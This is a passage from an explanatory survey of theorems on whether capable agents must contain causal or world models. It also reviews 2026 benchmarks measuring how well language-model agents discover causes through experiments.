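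*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent learns about each intervention from outside the causal graph. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without being told about a change can also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem still applies.

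The reply is correct, but it covers only agents that can do well without being told about the intervention. The doctor in the example observes nothing about the patients, so without being told, even a doctor with a perfect causal model would have to make the same decision every time and would often be wrong. An agent can achieve low regret under unannounced changes only if it can learn enough about what has changed from its observations.

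The post also describes a smaller gap in the proof. Some steps hide one or more of the agent's inputs, and Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention. According to the post, it isn't one, because fixing an input at a constant value would also change everything else that the input affects.

An agent can also adapt by trial and error after each change. A bandit learner could try both decisions in every new ward and eventually find the better one. An observer could still infer the causal graph from its final choices, but the learner would have got the information from the new trials. Richens and Everitt's conclusion about what an agent must already have learned therefore applies only to agents that adapt without retraining.

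### Whether the model is inside the agent

The LessWrong post's main criticism is that "world model" is a misleading name for what the theorem recovers. The term suggests a part of the agent that the agent consults when making decisions, but the theorem is about what an outsider can work out from those decisions. A doctor could in principle memorise a long list of flip points, such as 2/3 and 1/4, without ever thinking about how the diseases are related, and the list would still determine the causal graph.

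The result also depends on which variables the outsider chooses. Someone could question the same doctor about salt intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, or about diet, heart risk and life expectancy, and recover a different graph each time. The post compares this to constructing a utility function from a person's bets. Such a function exists if the bets are consistent enough, even if the person never calculated any utilities. The post suggests treating the recovered graph as the causal beliefs implied by the agent's behaviour.

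Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that each can be calculated from the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise interprets the theorem as leaving open whether or how the agent represents the model. It also lists recovering such models as an open problem, since the known algorithm needs an unlimited number of exact answers from the agent.

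Researchers have to look inside an agent to learn what it contains. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those it had trained on. This is direct evidence that the network uses an internal model, although only for one network and one game.

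### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one and can get from any state to any other. The probability of the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. A *world model* here is an estimate of these *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a).

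A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

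|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses a flip in the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70 percent of tries. The robot must press one of two buttons and then try 100 times. It succeeds if it presses the left button and picks up the cup at most k times, or presses the right button and picks up the cup more than k times. An ideal robot presses the right button when k is 69 or less and the left one when k is 70 or more, so the value of k at which its choice flips shows that the probability is about 0.7.

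With goals of depth 101, the bound on the error in this probability is 9 percentage points, even if the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. At depth 10,001, it is less than one point. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore know its environment accurately, even if it often fails. The bound is less useful for rare events, because an error of one percentage point is large compared with a probability of 0.1 percent.

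A short-sighted agent does not need a causal model. If it must achieve its goal immediately after its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose one way of pushing a door opens it 90 percent of the time and another way 80 percent. An agent that wants the door open will choose the first, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 20 and 10 percent. Richens and colleagues proved that knowing the policy of an optimal agent of this kind may not narrow the possible values of a transition probability.

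An agent with one long-term goal also needs less than a full model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward function carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to record the policy's action in each state. A full model of such an environment can have up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

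Richens and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments of this size. They trained agents on records of random actions, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A low average failure rate may therefore be enough to recover the probabilities in practice, at least in small environments.

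### What transition probabilities leave out

A model of transition probabilities can predict the results of the agent's own actions and still leave out causal arrows. Suppose each state consists of one day's air pressure and barometer reading, and none of the agent's actions moves the needle directly. The agent can learn exactly how likely each combination is on the next day. But as with the station's records, the probabilities fit either an arrow from pressure to needle or one from needle to pressure.

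The difference between the two graphs doesn't matter for any goal the agent can pursue with its existing actions, because the combined probabilities are all it needs to plan. It matters if someone else holds the needle low, because the graphs then predict different pressures. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge pursuing new goals requires, since transition probabilities contain some.

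Their theorem, like the earlier one, is about information contained in the policy, and they don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan. The probabilities recovered from the policy are the true ones, not the agent's beliefs. To recover an agent's possibly mistaken beliefs, one would have to assume that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, which already assumes that it has a model.

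### The theorems of 2026

The 2025 proof assumed an agent that never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. Some such limit is necessary because, in the gripper example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button picks the better button half the time, so it always has at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the gripper. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover the model. When the agent doesn't see the full state, however, recovery depends on goals that refer to the underlying states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the transition probabilities may be impossible to recover.

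In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) weakens the performance requirement to low *average* regret over a set of test goals. This standard is more realistic and fits what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment. Nayebi calls the results *selection theorems* because they show what internal structure good performance selects for.

Nayebi also states when the recovered model is causal. Its estimates describe the effects of do(a) only if the agent's choosing a matches that intervention, and any mismatch adds to the error. A mismatch could arise if a hidden factor influenced both the choice and the result, as drink and blinking lights did in the casino. Even with a perfect match, the estimates don't identify causal relations between variables in the same state, such as the pressure and the needle.

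Transition probabilities also aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions, unless the environment involves no chance. In the hospital example, an agent could know all of them and still be unable to tell whether an untreated patient would have recovered with treatment.

Nayebi asks what an agent that sees only part of the state must be able to predict about its future observations. An agent that has to bet on or against rain will bet on it whether the chance is 60 or 90 percent, so its bet doesn't distinguish the two. A choice between betting on rain and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning reveals more. If the agent prefers the rain bet to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent one, it is treating the chance of rain as between 65 and 75 percent. Nayebi proved that if the agent has low average regret on enough of these choices, its predictions can be recovered.

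Low regret also requires memory. Suppose two journeys end at junctions that look identical, but the exit is on the left with probability 0.9 after one journey and 0.1 after the other. An agent that can't remember which journey it made and always bets on the left has the best possible success rate after the first journey but only a ninth of the best possible after the second, an average shortfall of 44 percent. No other rule that ignores the journey does better on average. Nayebi compares memory that tracks lasting changes in circumstances to emotion, but the theorem requires only that the agent remember whatever changes the best bet.

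Two other papers deal with agents that have incomplete information. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the environment can be restarted, which makes it possible to recreate a situation and question the agent about it repeatedly. An approximate restart adds only a small error. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a problem like the one raised on LessWrong. In the theorems of 2024 and 2025, the agent receives a label for its environment or goal, and comparing its choices under different labels reveals the model. Without the label, the agent can rely only on its own history, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

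All these theorems relate what an agent must know to what its tasks require, and Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent that only forecasts storms from an undisturbed barometer can do as well as anyone with the same reading, even if it doesn't know whether moving the needle changes the pressure. It would need to know this only if the tests included days when someone moves the needle.

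## How well language-model agents find causes by experiment

A language model has probably read that a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, so a barometer would be a poor test of whether it can find causes by experiment. Researchers therefore use structural causal models that a program generates at random. The program hides the graph and the equations, so the agent has to learn them from data and its own interventions. Some tests give the variables meaningless names. Others use familiar names but assign the causal roles at random, so what the model remembers about the subject is as likely to mislead it as to help. Researchers can also compare the agent's answer with the correct graph, which they have because the program generated it.

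### Scoring a graph

Suppose the true graph has four arrows, A → B, B → C, C → D and A → D, and an agent submits A → B, C → B and C → D. *Precision* is the share of submitted arrows that are correct, here 2/3. *Recall* is the share of true arrows that the agent found, here 2/4. *Directed F1* combines the two, and counts a reversed arrow as wrong:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57.

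A perfect graph scores 1. *Structural Hamming distance* instead counts the pairs of variables where the agent added, missed or reversed an arrow, so a perfect graph has a distance of 0. This agent reversed the arrow between B and C and missed the one from A to D, which gives it a distance of 2.

### Correct predictions from incomplete graphs

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory with crystals that have properties such as temperature and conductivity. The agent receives some earlier measurements and can adjust the properties of a test crystal, one at a time. The same hidden model governs the test crystal and a target crystal. The agent must then predict the target crystal's resonance frequency from its other properties, and submit a causal graph and an equation for the frequency.

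The adjustments are shift interventions. Suppose temperature = 20 + 2 × pressure, and the pressure is 10. If the agent enters 50 for the temperature, the 50 replaces only the 20, so the temperature rises from 40 to 70. The agent can still learn which way the arrows point, but it would be wrong to assume that the temperature was now 50 and no longer depended on pressure.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high got these results with six variables:

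| What the agent had | Correct predictions | Directed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 |
| 5 observations and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent can predict well without having found the mechanism, but their result shows only that this prediction task doesn't require the whole graph, not that the agent had the mechanism wrong. The agent's score of 0.47 combines a precision of 1.00 with a recall of 0.32, so every arrow it drew was correct. It found all the arrows into the frequency and left out most of the others. It didn't need the others because it could see all the target crystal's other properties and could fit an equation for the frequency to the records. It may also have been sensible to leave out arrows whose direction it couldn't determine from the observations.

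Good interventions chosen by someone else did not replace the agent's own. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions on four variables, its prediction accuracy rose from 48 to 90 percent, but its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The model seems to have used the results mainly to fit the frequency equation.

GPT-5-mini also tended to settle on an answer too early. It left about half its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, but the failed runs, unlike the successful ones, usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against all its measurements before answering, and its success rate with four variables rose from 48 to 60 percent. That is only six more successes on 50 graphs, so some of the gain could be luck, but the check requires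 no further experiments.

Larger graphs remained difficult even for the stronger model. GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly with three variables but only 64 percent of them with seven. Its seven-variable graphs had an average distance of 4.8 from the true ones, which had about ten arrows each.

### A classical algorithm with a simple rule

In the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, Deb and colleagues scored agents only on the graph. Each agent received between 15 and 50 observations of four to seven variables, and could then fix one variable at a time. It had at most two more interventions than the minimum needed to determine every arrow.

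The competing program used the PC algorithm to find the equivalence class. It then intervened on whichever variable had the most links of unknown direction, setting it 3 units above its average, and drew an arrow to each neighbour whose average moved by more than 0.5.

| Method | Directed F1 | Precision | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with the simple rule | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% | 4.79 |
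| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 8.18 |

Random graphs did so well because the true graphs had many arrows. In the smallest graphs, arrows joined five of the six pairs of variables, so an arrow drawn at random had a 5/12 chance of being right. Deb and colleagues found that the random score fell to 16.9 percent with sparser graphs. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on this test. Sonnet's arrows were correct no more often than random ones, though it found more of the true arrows.

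The PC program succeeded because it could intervene. When it could only observe, its F1 was 13.6 percent, since it leaves a link undirected if the data don't determine its direction. Sonnet scored slightly higher without interventions (36.1 percent) than with them, and GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Tools for calculating correlations and testing independence didn't help the models either. When given these tools, they ran more tests, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows.

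These results come from 48 graphs, eight at each of six levels of difficulty, which is too few for fine comparisons. The conditions also favoured the PC program, because the systems were linear and had no hidden confounders. The language models had to read columns of numbers and could not write code. At the two levels with the least data, Sonnet beat PC by 36.9 to 30.7 percent and by 31.9 to 15.2 percent.

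### Adults and the blicket detector

A simpler test of learning by experiment uses the *blicket detector*, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. This machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. It can follow an OR rule, where any blicket is enough, or an AND rule, where all of them must be present. In 2014, Lucas and colleagues found that preschool children inferred AND rules more readily than adults, who tended to assume OR. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests on a similar machine, and reported that the models had the same kinds of bias as people.

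In the earlier studies of adults, the experimenter chose what people saw. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. They then had to name the objects that worked and choose between the two rules. Six language models did the same task. The table shows how often each got both the objects and the rule right:

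| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans on the AND rule. No model could have beaten this group, because they defined it as people with perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, but the comparison uses few distinct problems, since each model saw the same six pairs of working objects four times under each rule.

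The AND rule is harder because no object does anything by itself. If two of the four objects work, someone can solve any OR machine by testing each object alone, which takes four tests. If nothing happens, they can test three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The machine stays off exactly when a working object is missing, so eight tests are enough for either rule. On the AND machine, successful adults used 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 used 10.4. The adults didn't know in advance that these were the only two possible rules, which may explain some of their extra tests. The average for all adults was 9.6, so those who failed must have stopped after an average of about six.

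Another 102 adults watched the tests that the first group had chosen. They saw the same evidence, but only 45 percent identified the right objects on the AND machine, compared with 69 percent of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12 percent succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning an experiment helps only if one sees its outcome. The third group's result is hard to interpret, though, because anyone who thought the results came from their own tests would have been misled.

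### Where more recent models fail

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are no longer among the strongest models. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones on faulty production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre whose output has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and must recommend a repair and explain the cause. The repair counts as successful if it achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement.

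| Model | Working repair | Working repair and correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 17% |

Agents that tried a working repair during their experiments almost always recommended it, so their main difficulty was finding one. They did worst when two independent causes had each reduced the output, and equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. The three models repaired between 0 and 6 percent of the systems with two causes. Fixing one cause improves the output, so an agent might stop there.

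Chen and colleagues also gave models causal questions that stated what to compare or decide. Opus 5.5 answered up to 94 percent correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90 percent correctly but passed fewer than 4 percent of the repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which did best on the repair tasks, answered at most 77 percent of the questions correctly. How well a model answers well-defined causal questions therefore does not reliably predict how well it will investigate when it isn't told what to test.

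Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness across 13 models in *Causal Discovery Bench*. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate the size of each effect. Varying one variable alone shows only its total effect, so the agents also had to hold other variables fixed.

Liu and colleagues attributed 94 percent of the errors they could classify in linear systems to the design of experiments rather than to the conclusions drawn from them. This figure exaggerates the difference because their method assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and an agent that never tests a variable cannot misread the result. Their direct comparison is better evidence. One model found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in 9 when given the same amount of data from experiments that measured only total effects.

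Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the success rate in linear systems from 17 to 78 percent, but mostly because agents tried more variables. Even with the largest budget, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15 percent of episodes. These systems had no hidden variables, so an agent with enough observations could instead estimate each direct effect statistically. In 80 percent of the linear episodes with stored observations, agents had enough data to do this but didn't. Basic statistical tools improved results considerably for several families of models, unlike in Deb and colleagues' test.

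### Choosing AI research experiments

Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved only 17 percent of the repair tasks, yet it chose AI research experiments more efficiently than human experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results. The models and the human experts all used the same coding agent, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison.

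Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics processor. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert the full 40. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, Opus's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

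Both results are plausible because the tasks differ. A model that has read thousands of machine-learning papers can use that knowledge in TasteVal, where it also has internet access, but the knowledge is useless in tasks with hidden causal models. A TasteVal agent also sees a reliable estimate of its submission's score after each attempt, so it can keep whatever works without knowing why, much as a bandit learner does. In Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, the agent never sees the true objective, and in some of them a control improves the reported output without fixing anything.

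Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Their finding is good evidence that a current model can choose productive experiments in a field it knows well. It doesn't show that the model can isolate causes in an unfamiliar system, where models fail most often in the other tests.

### Who should decide on the graph?

In most of these tests, the language model both chooses the experiments and infers the causal graph. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that it should never infer the graph itself. They would let an agent inspect the data, explain the assumptions behind each method and run the method the user selects. But the arrows must come from a formal algorithm, and the agent's own beliefs may enter only as assumptions that a person has explicitly approved. Otherwise, they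 argue, nobody can tell whether an arrow reflects the data, something the model once read or an invented explanation.

Zheng and colleagues built an online system on this principle and demonstrated it on nearly 20,000 people's answers to 50 personality questions. The agent could, for instance, explain why the data called for a method that allows hidden variables, but it couldn't add an arrow to the graph or name a hidden variable "extraversion" as though the data had established it. They didn't compare the system's accuracy with that of an agent that draws its own graph.

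Deb and colleagues' results support this division of labour when an algorithm's assumptions hold and there are enough data. Liu and colleagues' test also supports it, because some agents had sufficient observations but never made the calculation. But an algorithm that only analyses the data it is given can't make up for poorly chosen experiments, and Zheng and colleagues' system works with existing observations. An agent investigating a new system also needs a good way to choose its next experiment.

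*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose explicit models of how a system works, and Bayesian calculations to weigh them against the data and choose experiments to tell them apart. This keeps some of the benefit of the language model's training, since experimental results can favor a better proposal over a wrong one. It still depends on the language model proposing something close to the truth.

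Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make a much stronger claim, that neither fine-tuning a language model nor giving it examples can make it reliable at judging graphs. Their theorem concerns a model that scores possible answers. If two answers look nearly the same to the model, their scores must be close:

difference in scores ≤ B × κ × √(2δ).

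Here δ measures how different the answers look, κ limits the size of the features the model uses, and B limits how much weight it can put on them. In larger graphs, the few words that distinguish a right answer from a wrong one make up a smaller share of the text, so δ shrinks.

The theorem applies to networks whose features barely change during training, but many real networks learn new features. Even where the theorem applies, a small difference in scores can be enough to pick the right answer. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0 out of 100 on the original benchmark that Roy and Parbhoo used, compared with 93.2 for their best system.

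That system keeps probabilities for several candidate graphs and repeatedly asks a language model questions such as "does C change if someone sets A?" It treats each answer as the result of an experiment, although no one sets A. The model has only a written list of correlations and independences, which is the same for the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C. Setting A would change C in the chain but not in the fork, and the list gives the model no basis for answering differently. Roy and Parbhoo's proof that the system finds the right graph assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time, which the list can't ensure in the cases where an experiment would be needed.

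Roy and Parbhoo's method helps models reason about a text. One model's score on the original benchmark rose from 34.2 to 93.2 when it answered a series of small questions instead of one large one. The benchmark's questions are about whether a claim holds in every graph that fits the listed correlations, so solving it requires no experiment. Roy and Parbhoo also report a growing advantage over fine-tuned models on a larger benchmark with up to 24 variables. The correct answer to every question in that benchmark's test set is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100 percent. Their best system scored at most 86.
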